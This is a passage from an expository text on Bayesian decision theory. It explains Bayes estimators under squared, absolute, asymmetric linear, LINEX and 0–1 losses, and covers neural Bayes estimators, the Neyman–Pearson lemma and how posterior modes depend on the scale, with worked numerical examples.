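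Hoff points out that the subjective Bayesian can also use the posterior to predict new data or to give a range of probable values. These uses depend on the posterior being a credible description of θ, which weights chosen for convenience don't guarantee. Treating the prior as weights also relies on the risk function, which Randrianarisoa observes tacitly assumes that the problem will come up many times. This assumption suits a producer who ships thousands of batches, but it is harder to apply to a single decision that no one will repeat. Treating the prior as belief avoids the assumption but requires a prior that the decision maker is willing to defend.

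### Computing a Bayes rule

Each side of the theorem gives a method of computation. In the first, a computer draws a large sample of values θ₁, …, θ_K from the posterior for the observed x, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long sequence of values whose distribution approaches the posterior. The average of L(θ_k, a) over the sample approximates the posterior risk of a, and the computer searches for the action that minimises this average. A regulator and an engineer with different losses can use the same sample, but new data require a new one.

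The second method approximates the whole rule. A computer draws θ from the prior, simulates an observation x from the model f(x | θ), and repeats this many times. It then fits a function δ that minimises the average of L(θ_k, δ(x_k)) over the simulated pairs. This average estimates the integrated risk. In a simulation of 10,000 batches, about 1,800 flagged batches would be bad and 1,600 good. Holding all the flagged batches gives a total loss of about 1,600, while shipping them gives about 18,000, so the fitted rule holds them without anyone calculating a posterior.

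When the fitted function is a neural network, statisticians call the result a neural Bayes estimator. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the task as ordinary supervised regression, with the simulated data as inputs and the parameters as targets. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) cites an application of the method to time series as early as 1997. The method's main attraction is that it needs only a way to simulate data, which is often much easier than evaluating f(x | θ).

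The other attraction is speed after training. In *Neural Simulation-Based Inference for space-time Gaussian processes* (2026), Loret, Clarotto and colleagues spent about 2 hours on simulation and 17 on training for a model of solar radiation. They then re-estimated its parameters at each minute over most of a day, each time from the preceding 20 minutes of data. However, the network can perform poorly on data unlike those in its training set. *Joint modeling of low and high extremes using a multivariate extended generalized Pareto distribution* (2025) therefore recommends a prior vague enough to cover every situation in which someone may use the network. Changing the loss or prior generally requires further training.

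In *Divide-and-Conquer Neural Bayes Estimation for Spatial and Spatiotemporal Point Process Models* (2026), Kang, Zammit-Mangion and colleagues measured these benefits and drawbacks for models of where and when events occur. Their first model has a hidden random surface that makes events denser in some places than in others. They divided the map into overlapping blocks and trained one network to summarise a block and another to combine the summaries, each on 100,000 simulated datasets. Training took 5.2 minutes in total. The trained estimator then took about 0.002 seconds per dataset, compared with about 109 hours for MCMC. In 400 test datasets, the network's 95% intervals contained the true value between 94.8% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the parameter.

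The 5.2 minutes do not include the simulations. A dataset for the second network took 13.54 seconds to generate on average, so generating 100,000 one after another would take about 376 hours, less than the time for four MCMC runs. The team ran the simulations in parallel. Their second model was a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events nearby more likely for a while. For this model, a simulated dataset took 24.5 minutes and an MCMC run took only 64 minutes. At these rates, generating the training data takes as much computing time as about 38,000 MCMC runs, so the method saves computation only if the network replaces more runs than that.

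The network was also somewhat less accurate than MCMC for the Hawkes process. For the parameter that governs how quickly an event's effect fades, the network's root mean squared error was 0.58, compared with 0.42 for MCMC. The network's intervals were about 40% longer on average, although both methods' intervals covered the true value 94% of the time. Kang and colleagues consider the accuracy comparable overall, but this gap suggests that the network had not quite reached the Bayes rule for that parameter.

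They also applied both methods to 484 North Atlantic right whale calls recorded in Cape Cod Bay in 2009. Here the same fading parameter measures how long whales take to answer a call. The network's estimate was about 15 minutes and the MCMC estimate was about 20, although both aimed at the median of the same posterior. Training makes the loss small on average over simulated datasets, but the estimator can still miss the Bayes estimate for a particular dataset. A long MCMC run may therefore be worthwhile when a single dataset is important.

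## Squared error and related losses: mean, median and quantiles

A Bayes rule minimises posterior risk separately for each x, so the Bayes estimate of a single number is the value that minimises the average loss over the posterior. This is the posterior mean under squared error and the posterior median under absolute error. If the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates differently, the estimate shifts to make the more heavily penalised error less likely.

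### The posterior mean

Let m be the posterior mean E[θ | x]. For any estimate a, the error splits into two parts, θ − a = (θ − m) + (m − a). If the posterior variance is finite, squaring both sides and averaging over the posterior gives

E[(θ − a)² | x] = Var(θ | x) + (a − m)².

The cross term disappears because θ − m has posterior mean zero. The variance does not depend on a, and the last term is zero only when a = m. The posterior mean is therefore the only minimiser, and the minimum posterior risk is the posterior variance.

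The Bayes risk is therefore the average posterior variance. Someone with no data would report the prior mean and expect a loss equal to the prior variance. By the law of total variance, the prior variance equals the average posterior variance plus the variance of the Bayes estimate across datasets. The data reduce the expected loss by the variance of the estimate, so an experiment that would hardly change the estimate, whatever its result, is worth little under squared error.

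A posterior mean can exist even when the prior has no mean. *Bayes estimation* gives the example of a Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(1 + θ²), for the mean of a normal observation X with variance 1. Under squared error, a Bayes estimator exists whenever some estimator has finite integrated risk, and the estimator X has integrated risk 1 under any prior. The Cauchy prior's heavy tails matter most when the observation is far from zero. At x = 10, the Cauchy prior moves the estimate only about 0.2 towards zero, while a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 moves it by 5.

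If the squared error has a positive weight w(θ), setting the derivative of the posterior risk to zero gives E[w(θ)(θ − a) | x] = 0. This yields the formula quoted earlier,

a = E[w(θ)θ | x] / E[w(θ) | x],

provided that both expectations are finite. The estimate moves towards values of θ at which errors are expensive.

Squared error is not the only loss that leads to the posterior mean. *UMVUE-Type Estimators under Bregman Losses* (2026) credits Banerjee and colleagues with showing that the same holds for every Bregman loss. These losses have the form

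L(θ, a) = φ(θ) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(θ − a),

where φ is a strictly convex function. The loss is the gap, at θ, between φ and its tangent line at a. Choosing φ(θ) = θ² gives squared error. For any φ, the posterior risk of a exceeds that of m by φ(m) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(m − a), which is positive unless a = m. The Kullback–Leibler loss for a proportion is also a Bregman loss, so it gives the same estimate of the proportion as squared error does.

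### A normal mean

In the normal example with prior mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean is x/2. Halving the observation cuts the variance from 1 to 0.25 and adds a squared bias of θ²/4. As found earlier, x/2 therefore has a lower mean squared error than x when |θ| is below √3, or about 1.73.

The prior gives this range a probability of about 92%. Outside it the bias can be large, and at θ = 3 it raises the risk of X/2 to 2.5. The squared bias averages 0.25 over the prior, so the integrated risk of X/2 is 0.5, half that of X.

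For n observations with variance σ² and a normal prior with variance τ², Balakrishnan (2016), in *Lecture 10*, gives the estimate as a weighted average of the sample average and the prior mean, with weights proportional to n/σ² and 1/τ². When both variances are 1, the prior has the same effect as one extra observation equal to the prior mean, and the risk is (n + θ²)/(n + 1)².

With more data, a badly placed prior does less harm. If θ = 3 and n = 10, the Bayes estimator has risk 0.157 and the sample average has risk 0.1. At n = 100 the two risks are 0.0107 and 0.01. By Hoff's formula, the Bayes estimator has the lower risk when θ is within √(2 + 1/n) of zero. This distance changes less, falling from 1.73 for one observation towards 1.41 as n grows.

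### A proportion

Suppose 7 of 10 independent trials succeed, and the prior for the success probability θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior density is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, so the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so the posterior mean is 8/12, or about 0.667.

For x successes in n trials, the estimate is (x + 1)/(n + 2), as if the statistician had seen one more success and one more failure. In this example, it is a weighted average of the observed proportion, 0.7, with weight 10/12, and the prior mean, 0.5, with weight 2/12. The posterior median is about 0.676. The posterior mode, the estimate associated with 0–1 loss, is 0.7.

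The observed proportion X/n has risk θ(1 − θ)/n under squared error. Balakrishnan averages this over the uniform prior and gets 1/(6n), which is 0.0167 for ten trials. The posterior mean has average risk 1/(6(n + 2)), or 0.0139 for ten trials. With ten trials, the posterior mean has the lower risk when θ is between about 0.14 and 0.86, and X/n has the lower risk outside that range.

But X/n can also give an implausible answer. After no successes in ten trials it is 0, which would mean that success is impossible. *Bayes estimation* points out that a Bayes estimator under squared error can't be 0 here if the prior puts any probability strictly between 0 and 1. With the uniform prior the estimate is 1/12, or about 0.083. Another beta prior, with both parameters equal to √n/2, gives the minimax estimate.

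The observed proportion x/n is a Bayes estimator under a different loss. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), which makes the loss from a given error about 25 times as large at θ = 0.01 as at θ = 0.5. With the uniform prior, the weighted formula then gives x/n. The formula fails when there are no successes, because E[w(θ) | x] is infinite, but x/n is still the Bayes estimate because 0 is the only estimate with finite posterior risk. The same argument applies to 1 after n successes.

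### Bias and Bayes estimators

Both X/2 and (X + 1)/(n + 2) are biased, as is every Bayes estimator under squared error unless its Bayes risk is zero.

To prove this, let T be the posterior mean of θ and suppose that T is also unbiased, so that E[T | θ] = θ for every θ. Consider the average of the product Tθ over both the prior and the data. Averaging over θ first, with X fixed, gives E[Tθ] = E[T²], because T is the posterior mean. Averaging over X first, with θ fixed, gives E[Tθ] = E[θ²], because T is unbiased. All three averages are therefore equal, and

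E[(T − θ)²] = E[T²] − 2E[Tθ] + E[θ²] = 0.

This proof assumes that θ² and T² have finite averages, but *Bayes estimation* proves the result without this assumption. Zero Bayes risk means that the data determine θ exactly, with probability one under the prior, so the theorem covers every ordinary estimation problem.

Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, found that the Bayes risk equals the average over the prior of θ(θ − E[T | θ]), where θ − E[T | θ] is the negative of the estimator's bias. In the normal example, X/2 falls short of θ by θ/2 on average, so the product is θ²/2 and its average over the prior is 0.5. If the estimator were unbiased, θ − E[T | θ] would be zero, and so would the Bayes risk.

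Unbiasedness and the Bayes property are similar requirements because, as Noorbaloochi and Meeden show, each is a set of equations that makes the average error zero. An unbiased estimator's error averages zero over repeated datasets at each fixed θ, while a posterior mean's error averages zero over the possible values of θ at each fixed x. Someone who has data knows x but not θ, so the Bayesian requirement is at least as relevant to them. Yet the word "bias", as Hoff observes, suggests that prior beliefs have corrupted the data.

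Suppose a laboratory measures many quantities whose true values follow the normal prior. The quantities measured as 2 have true values that average 1. For them, the unbiased estimate, 2, is too high by 1 on average, while the biased estimate, 1, is right on average.

Requiring unbiasedness can also produce absurd estimates. The only unbiased estimator of θ² from two trials equals 1 after two successes and 0 otherwise, so it gives 0 after one success and one failure, even though a success rules out θ = 0. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of θ² is 0.1 after no successes, 0.3 after one and 0.6 after two. The posterior mean's integrated risk is about 0.047, compared with 0.133 for the unbiased estimator. *Bayes estimation* considers bias a lesser fault than such absurd estimates.

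The theorem depends on the loss. Under the weighted loss for a proportion, X/n is both unbiased and Bayes, yet its risk is 1/n at every θ. Under ordinary squared error, X/n would need a prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is improper.

Bickel and Blackwell (1967), in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, extended the theorem to a class of other losses and gave counterexamples that show its limits. They used Erich Lehmann's general definition of unbiasedness, which depends on the loss. Under absolute error, for example, it requires the median of the estimator, not its mean, to equal θ.

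### The median and unequal linear costs

For absolute error, imagine raising the estimate a by a small amount ε. The loss grows by ε if θ is below the estimate and falls by ε if θ is above it. The posterior risk therefore changes by approximately

ε[P(θ < a | x) − P(θ > a | x)].

Raising the estimate lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the posterior probability lies above the estimate. The best estimate is therefore the posterior median, which has equal probability on each side.

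A median need not be unique. If θ is 0 or 1 with posterior probability ½ each, every estimate from 0 to 1 has the same posterior risk under absolute error, while only ½ minimizes the posterior risk under squared error. DeGroot and Rao, in *Bayes Estimation with Convex Loss*, treat the median and the mean as the Bayes estimates under the loss |θ − a|ᵏ with k = 1 and k = 2.

Now let each unit of underestimation cost u and each unit of overestimation cost v. Raising the estimate helps as long as u P(θ > a | x) is greater than v P(θ < a | x). For a continuous posterior, the two are equal when

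P(θ ≤ a | x) = u/(u + v).

*Bayesian statistics* states that when loss is proportional to the size of the error, but at different rates for underestimates and overestimates, the Bayes estimate is a quantile of the posterior. If an underestimate brings three times the loss of an equally large overestimate, the estimate is the 75% quantile. Similarly, a baker who loses 3 on each loaf short of demand and 1 on each unsold loaf should bake enough to meet demand on 75% of days. For the proportion with 7 successes in 10 trials, the 75% quantile is about 0.764, compared with a median of 0.676.

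For a normal posterior, the 75% quantile is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean. In the normal example the posterior standard deviation is 0.707, so the estimate rises from x/2 to about x/2 + 0.48.

Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, calculated this shift and the remaining expected loss for a range of cost ratios. Comparing that loss with the expected loss from reporting the mean shows how much the shift reduces expected loss.

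| Ratio of the two costs | Best shift from the mean, in standard deviations | Extra expected loss from reporting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 144% |

Ignoring a moderate asymmetry hardly matters, but ignoring a tenfold difference more than doubles the expected loss. If the loss grows with the square of the error instead, a ratio of 3 shifts the estimate by only 0.44 standard deviations. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so moving the estimate far in the less penalized direction soon leads to large losses too.

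### LINEX loss

With unequal linear costs, the loss per unit of error is constant on each side. The LINEX loss, short for "linear exponential", instead makes errors in one direction grow exponentially worse:

L(θ, a) = exp(c(a − θ)) − c(a − θ) − 1.

Hal Varian introduced LINEX loss in 1975, in work on property tax assessment. If c is positive, the loss grows exponentially for large overestimates and roughly linearly for large underestimates. *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023) gives a loss of 49.59 for an overestimate of 4 when c = 1. An underestimate of 4 has a loss of 3.02. A negative c reverses the asymmetry. When c is close to zero, the loss is approximately c²(a − θ)²/2, a multiple of squared error.

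The derivative of the posterior risk with respect to a is c exp(ca) E[exp(−cθ) | x] − c. Setting it to zero gives

a = −(1/c) log E[exp(−cθ) | x],

a formula that *Bayesian EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts Under Different Loss Functions* (2020) attributes to Arnold Zellner. For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance v, the expectation is exp(−cμ + c²v/2), and the estimate becomes

a = μ − cv/2.

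In the normal example with c = 1, the estimate is x/2 − 0.25. Its posterior risk is c²v/2 = 0.25, compared with exp(0.25) − 1 ≈ 0.284 for the posterior mean.

Flood forecasting calls for a negative c, because an underestimate, which may lead to deaths, is usually worse than an overestimate, which may cause an unnecessary evacuation. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) therefore uses LINEX loss to predict the height of a river's crest, which puts the prediction above the posterior mean.

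The LINEX shift is proportional to the posterior variance, while the shift under linear loss with unequal slopes is proportional to the posterior standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation therefore divides the LINEX shift by four but only halves the linear shift. LINEX loss is nearly symmetric for small errors, so its asymmetry matters less once the data make large errors unlikely. Under linear loss with unequal slopes, the ratio of the loss from an overestimate to the loss from an equally large underestimate is the same however small the error is.

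Cain and Janssen applied both losses to house valuation. They asked an estate agent what various valuation errors would cost and fitted several loss functions to the answers. In the linear version, overestimates were about 1.5 times as costly as underestimates. They also fitted a price model to 133 sales. The average price was about $110,000, and the model's residual standard deviation was about $8,500.

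Applying their formulas with this standard deviation lowers a predicted price by about $2,070 for unequal linear costs, $1,240 for unequal quadratic costs and $770 for LINEX loss. The largest adjustment is nearly three times the smallest, although all three losses describe the same agent's answers. The general shape of a loss can therefore matter even after someone has measured the loss. Here the practical effect is small, since every adjustment is below 2% of the average price.

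Heavy tails cause a more serious problem for LINEX loss. Cain and Janssen's predictive distribution was a Student's t with more than 100 degrees of freedom. It looks almost normal, but its tails make the expected LINEX loss infinite for every prediction, so the normal formula is only an approximation that ignores the extreme tail. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) suggests estimating the LINEX prediction from simulated posterior draws when no formula is available. But an average over finitely many draws is always finite, so the computation may not reveal that the true expectation is infinite.

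### When the choice changes the answer

If the posterior is symmetric, its median equals its mean, provided the mean exists. For a normal posterior, *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* notes that the posterior mean is the Bayes estimate under every convex loss that treats positive and negative errors alike. A convex loss can therefore change the estimate only if it penalizes the two kinds of error unequally. Even then, the change matters little when the posterior is narrow compared with the errors that would affect a decision.

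When a posterior is skewed, its mean and median differ. For the proportion, the mean is 0.667 and the median is 0.676, and reporting the median instead of the mean raises the expected squared error by only about 0.5%. The difference is larger if the cost of a project has an exponential posterior with mean 10, since the median is then 6.9. In that case, reporting the median raises the expected squared error by 9%, and reporting the mean raises the expected absolute error by 6%. These increases are modest given that the median is 31% below the mean, because posterior risk changes slowly near its minimum.

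The difference matters more when someone adds the estimates. For 100 such projects, the means add up to 1,000, the expected total cost. The medians add up to only 693, so a budget based on them would be far too small. The posterior mean of a sum is always the sum of the posterior means, but the same is not always true of medians.

Medians have an advantage when the scale is arbitrary. The odds of success, θ/(1 − θ), describe the same fact as the proportion θ. In the example with 7 successes in 10 trials, the posterior median of the odds is about 2.09, which is exactly the odds at the median proportion. The posterior mean of the odds is 2.67, but the mean proportion, 0.667, corresponds to odds of 2. Someone who uses squared error therefore has to decide whether to measure errors in the proportion or in the odds.

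The choice of loss also affects comparisons between forecasters. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) found that squared error was the most popular measure in academic forecasting, followed by absolute error and absolute percentage error. Suppose two forecasters hold the same skewed distribution for a future value, and one reports its mean while the other reports its median. If the distribution is correct, the mean will do better on average under squared error and the median under absolute error, although neither forecaster knows more than the other. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to ask for means and then score them by absolute error. An evaluator should therefore announce the loss before the forecasters choose what to report.

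## 0–1 loss, testing and the posterior mode

0–1 loss equals 0 for the correct answer and 1 for any other. It suits questions whose answers are either right or wrong, such as which of three writers wrote an anonymous pamphlet. Squared error and absolute error don't suit these questions because both grow with the distance between the estimate and the truth, and here there is no such distance.

When there are finitely many states, the posterior risk of answering a is

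Σ_{θ ≠ a} π(θ | x) = 1 − π(a | x),

which is the probability that a is wrong. The Bayes choice is therefore the most probable state, also known as the posterior mode. If the three writers have posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the historian should name the first, even though this answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

Under 0–1 loss, the integrated risk is the overall probability of error (Evans and Jang, 2024, *Relative belief inferences from decision theory*). In a test between two hypotheses, H0 and H1, the risk function gives the probabilities of a Type I error (choosing H1 when H0 is true) and a Type II error (choosing H0 when H1 is true) (Berestycki and Sejdinovic, 2019, *Foundations of Statistical Inference*).

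A rule with a low overall error rate can still be useless if one state is rare. Evans and Jang consider a test that is positive for 80% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it. If 1% of people have the disease, someone who tests positive has only a 14% probability of having it, so the most probable state is "healthy" whatever the result. Declaring everyone healthy is wrong for 1% of people, compared with about 5% for following the test, but it misses all the cases, including the 80% that the test would detect.

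Evans and Jang's remedy is to divide the loss by the prior probability of the true state. This cancels the prior, which has the same effect as using ordinary 0–1 loss with a uniform prior, so the best answer is the state with the highest likelihood f(x | θ), and the rule accepts the test result. However, these weights make the loss from a missed case 99 times the loss from a false alarm when 1% of people have the disease, and 999 times when 0.1% do. The harm to an untreated patient hardly depends on how many other people are ill, so it seems better to specify the losses directly.

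### Unequal costs and the threshold

Let c1 be the cost of wrongly choosing H1, c0 the cost of wrongly choosing H0, and p the posterior probability of H1. Choosing H1 has posterior risk c1(1 − p), and choosing H0 has posterior risk c0 p. H1 is therefore the better choice when

p > c1/(c0 + c1).

If the costs are equal, the threshold is ½. In the batch problem, let H1 be the hypothesis that the batch is bad. With c1 = 1 and c0 = 10, the producer should hold a batch when the probability that it is bad is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. When 20% of batches are bad, this probability is 52.9% after a flag and 3.0% without one, as found earlier, so the best rule is again "hold if flagged". If only 1% of batches were bad, a flagged batch would be bad with probability 4.3%, which is below the threshold, so the producer should ship everything.

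With more than two answers, one threshold is not enough. The general rule is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost given the probability of each class. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies this rule to classification. Suppose the producer can also pay 0.5 for a full inspection that reveals whether the batch is bad. If the batch is bad with probability p, shipping has expected cost 10p, holding has expected cost 1 − p, and inspecting costs 0.5. The producer should ship when p is below 5%, hold when it is above 50%, and inspect in between. If 10% of batches are bad, a flagged batch is bad with probability 1/3, so the producer should inspect it.

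The probabilities need to be accurate mainly near a threshold. With the original two actions, a producer who estimates p as 8% when it is really 12% will ship a batch that should be held back. An error of the same size at 50% would not change the decision.

### The likelihood ratio and the Neyman–Pearson lemma

Bayes' theorem has a simple form for two hypotheses. The posterior odds of H1 against H0 equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, f(x | H1)/f(x | H0). Since p exceeds the threshold exactly when the posterior odds exceed c1/c0, the Bayes rule chooses H1 when

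f(x | H1)/f(x | H0) > k, where k = c1 P(H0) / (c0 P(H1)).

If 20% of batches are bad, k is (1 × 0.8)/(10 × 0.2) = 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for a flag and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for no flag, so "hold if flagged" is the Bayes rule for any k between 0.125 and 4.5. The prior and the costs affect only the cut-off k, and the data affect only the likelihood ratio.

Neyman and Pearson arrived at the same kind of test in 1933 without using a prior or a loss function. They fixed the largest acceptable probability α of a Type I error and looked for the test with the lowest probability β of a Type II error. They proved that the best test is to choose H1 when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off that makes the Type I error probability equal to α.

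The Bayesian result gives a short proof. The integrated risk of any test is c0 P(H1) multiplied by kα + β, so the likelihood-ratio test with cut-off k has the smallest possible value of kα + β. Suppose that another test has error probabilities α′ and β′, with α′ no greater than α. Then kα′ + β′ ≥ kα + β, and rearranging gives

β′ ≥ β + k(α − α′) ≥ β.

The other test therefore cannot have a lower Type II error probability. Hult states a stronger form of the lemma, in which the likelihood-ratio tests are exactly the admissible rules for two states and any positive losses from error, provided that the tests with cut-offs of zero and infinity treat impossible observations correctly. A frequentist and a Bayesian who both use admissible tests can disagree only about the cut-off and what to do when the likelihood ratio equals it.

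Ties matter when the data take few values. In the batch problem, "hold if flagged" has a Type I error probability of 20%. To reduce this to 5%, a frequentist would hold each flagged batch with probability ¼, which cuts the share of bad batches detected from 90% to 22.5%. A Bayesian would accept this rule only if k were exactly 4.5, the value at which holding and shipping a flagged batch have equal posterior risk.

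Choosing α also implies a judgement about prior probabilities and losses, and the judgement implied by a fixed α changes with the amount of data. Suppose observations are normal with variance 1 and mean 0 under H0 or 2 under H1. For one observation x, the likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2). A test with α = 5% chooses H1 when x exceeds 1.645, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio threshold of k = 3.6. If the hypotheses have equal prior probability, this test minimises expected loss when the loss from a Type I error is 3.6 times that from a Type II error.

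With ten observations, the 5% test chooses H1 when their average exceeds 0.52, and k falls to about 0.00007. This is the best test for someone who assigns a Type II error about 15,000 times the loss of a Type I error, and few people would change their losses this much because of nine more observations. Keeping k at 3.6 instead moves the cut-off for the average to 1.06. The probability of a Type I error is then about 0.04% and that of a Type II error about 0.15%, so the extra data reduce both. A fixed 5% level is easier to defend when nobody can agree on priors or losses, but it does not avoid the trade-off between the errors.

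If a hypothesis covers many values of θ, a Bayesian averages the likelihood over the prior within that hypothesis. A continuous prior gives every single value of θ probability zero, so if H0 states that θ is exactly 0, no data can make H0 probable. Testing such an H0 makes sense only if the prior gives the value 0 a positive probability.

### A continuous parameter

Exact 0–1 loss is useless for estimating a continuous parameter. The posterior probability that θ equals any given estimate is zero, so every estimate has an expected loss of 1. Hoff therefore describes the posterior mode of a proportion as only "sort of" the Bayes estimator under this loss.

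The usual remedy is to allow a small tolerance ε and make the loss 0 when |a − θ| < ε and 1 otherwise. The posterior risk is then

1 − P(|θ − a| < ε | x),

and the best estimate is the centre of the interval of width 2ε that contains the most posterior probability. For the earlier beta posterior, based on 7 successes in 10 trials, the mode is 0.70. The best estimate is about 0.674 for ε = 0.2, 0.694 for ε = 0.1 and 0.6999 for ε = 0.01, so it approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks.

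The limit may still be a poor estimate. For the project whose cost had an exponential posterior with mean 10, the mode is 0. With a tolerance of 1, the best estimate is 1, because the interval from 0 to 2 contains more probability than any other interval of width 2. This estimate is reasonable if all errors larger than the tolerance are equally bad, but that is rarely true in budgeting.

Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, showed a gap in the argument that the Bayes estimates always approach the posterior mode, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, as ε shrinks. Many textbooks make this claim, reasoning that an interval of width 2ε around a contains a probability of about 2ε π(a | x), so maximising that probability should amount to maximising the posterior density. The approximation becomes accurate at each fixed a, but the rate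 can vary greatly between values of a, and the a that maximises the interval's probability can keep moving as ε changes.

Their counterexample is a continuous posterior density that equals 1 − √(2|θ|) around zero, where it has a sharp peak of height 1. Near each positive integer n, it has a flat-topped bump of height 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and width about 2⁻ⁿ. The unique mode is 0, but the density falls so steeply on both sides that a short interval around zero contains less probability than one of the same length on a suitable bump. The best estimate is near 4 for ε = 1/32 and near 6 for ε = 1/128. As ε shrinks to 0, the estimates go to infinity.

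Even here, the mode does almost as well as the best estimate. By their formulas, the interval around zero contains about 11% less probability than the best interval when ε = 1/32, and about 7% less when ε = 1/128. Because the density is continuous at zero, this relative shortfall tends to zero as ε does. Bassett and Deride proved more generally that, for posterior densities with a finite maximum, the shortfall disappears for some estimates that converge to the mode, even if it does not disappear for the mode itself. The mode is therefore a limit of approximate Bayes estimates even when the exact ones do not converge to it.

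They also gave a condition that rules out the problem. Suppose that for some height α, the set of θ at which the density is at least α is bounded and contains a small interval (or, with several parameters, a small ball). Then the Bayes estimates have at least one limit point as ε shrinks, and every limit point is a mode. If two peaks are equally high, the estimates may keep switching between them. The counterexample fails the condition because the set is unbounded for every α below 1, where infinitely many bumps reach that height, and for α = 1 it contains only the point 0.

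Most familiar posteriors satisfy the condition. Bassett and Deride proved that it holds for every single-peaked density, meaning one for which the set of points above any given height is convex. This includes all log-concave densities (those with a concave logarithm, such as the normal). The condition also holds for any continuous density that falls to zero far from the origin. The gap in the textbook argument therefore seldom matters when there are only a few ordinary parameters. Unknown functions are harder to handle, because their distributions may have no density in the usual sense. *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators in metric spaces* (2023) compares definitions of the mode based on the probabilities of shrinking balls, and finds that several satisfy the same reasonable axioms but behave very differently.

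For log-concave posteriors there is another justification, which needs no limit. Let φ(θ) = −log π(θ | x), and take the loss

L(θ, a) = φ(a) − φ(θ) − φ′(θ)(a − θ).

This is a Bregman loss with the truth and the estimate swapped. If the density is smooth and vanishes at both ends, φ′(θ) has posterior mean zero, so the expected loss is φ(a) plus a constant and is smallest at the mode. *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors* (2014) used this type of loss for problems such as image reconstruction, and *Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models* (2016) extended the result to a larger class of posteriors. The mode is therefore an exact Bayes estimate, but under a loss that depends on the prior and the precision of the measurements. How serious an error is in practice usually depends on neither, so this is a weak argument for the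 mode for anyone who knows how serious their errors are.

### The mode depends on the scale

The beta posterior with parameters 8 and 4 has a density proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, with its maximum at θ = 7/10. Now describe the same proportion by its log-odds, λ = log(θ/(1 − θ)). Changing variables multiplies the density by dθ/dλ = θ(1 − θ), so the density of λ is proportional to

θ⁸(1 − θ)⁴.

This is largest at θ = 8/12, or about 0.667. Two people with the same data and prior would therefore report 0.70 or 0.667, depending only on whether they maximise the density of the proportion or of its log-odds.

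Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds*, explains that the two people are answering different questions. Each looks for the most probable small interval of a fixed length, but one measures length in θ and the other in λ. An interval of length 0.1 in log-odds covers about 0.025 of the θ scale near θ = 0.5 but only 0.009 near θ = 0.9, so using log-odds favours values near ½. Jermyn's own example is a two-dimensional normal distribution centred at the origin. In rectangular coordinates the density is highest at the origin. In polar coordinates it is highest at a positive distance from the origin, because a ring of fixed width covers more area further out. That distance is 1 if each rectangular coordinate has variance 1.

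This difficulty does not arise when there are finitely many states, since relabelling a state leaves its probability unchanged. An increasing change of scale also takes the posterior median of a single parameter to the median on the new scale, as the odds example showed, but the posterior mean generally lacks this property.

One remedy is to choose a convenient scale. MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, showed that methods that fit a normal curve around a mode can work better with a many-category version of log-odds than with the probabilities themselves. Log-odds also avoid some extreme estimates. With a uniform prior on θ and no successes in ten trials, the posterior mode is 0 on the θ scale, but the mode on the log-odds scale corresponds to θ = 1/12.

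Another remedy is to divide the posterior density by a reference density that changes with the scale in the same way, so that the factor θ(1 − θ) cancels. *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (2014) describes Druilhet and Marin's proposal to use the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distribution changes with the parameter. For the beta posterior, the resulting estimate of θ is 7.5/11, or about 0.682, on either scale. Jermyn derives the same reference density geometrically and argues that it is essentially the only natural choice.

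The invariance of such an estimate does not make it suitable for a particular decision. A tolerance of 0.01 in the proportion and a tolerance of 0.01 in the log-odds define different losses, and someone who knows which errors are harmless can choose between them. Jermyn notes that the problem does not arise when the application fully determines the loss.

### All correct or few errors

When an answer has several parts, 0–1 loss is the same whether one part is wrong or several are. Suppose a doctor must say whether a patient has each of two conditions, writing 1 for present and 0 for absent. The posterior probabilities are 0.4 for 00, 0.3 for 10 and 0.3 for 11.

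| Answer | Probability that both parts are correct | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1.3 |

The most probable pair is 00, but 10 has the fewest expected errors. The first condition is present with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, so choosing the more probable value for each condition separately gives 10.

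In machine learning, Hamming loss is the fraction of an answer's parts that are wrong, and subset 0/1 loss is 0–1 loss on the whole answer. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, show that minimising Hamming loss requires only each label's own probability, even if the labels are strongly dependent. Minimising subset 0/1 loss requires finding the most probable combination of labels, so dependence matters. They criticise studies that credit a method's success to its use of dependence without saying which loss they mean. The two losses give the same answer if the labels are independent given the data, or if one combination has a probability above ½.

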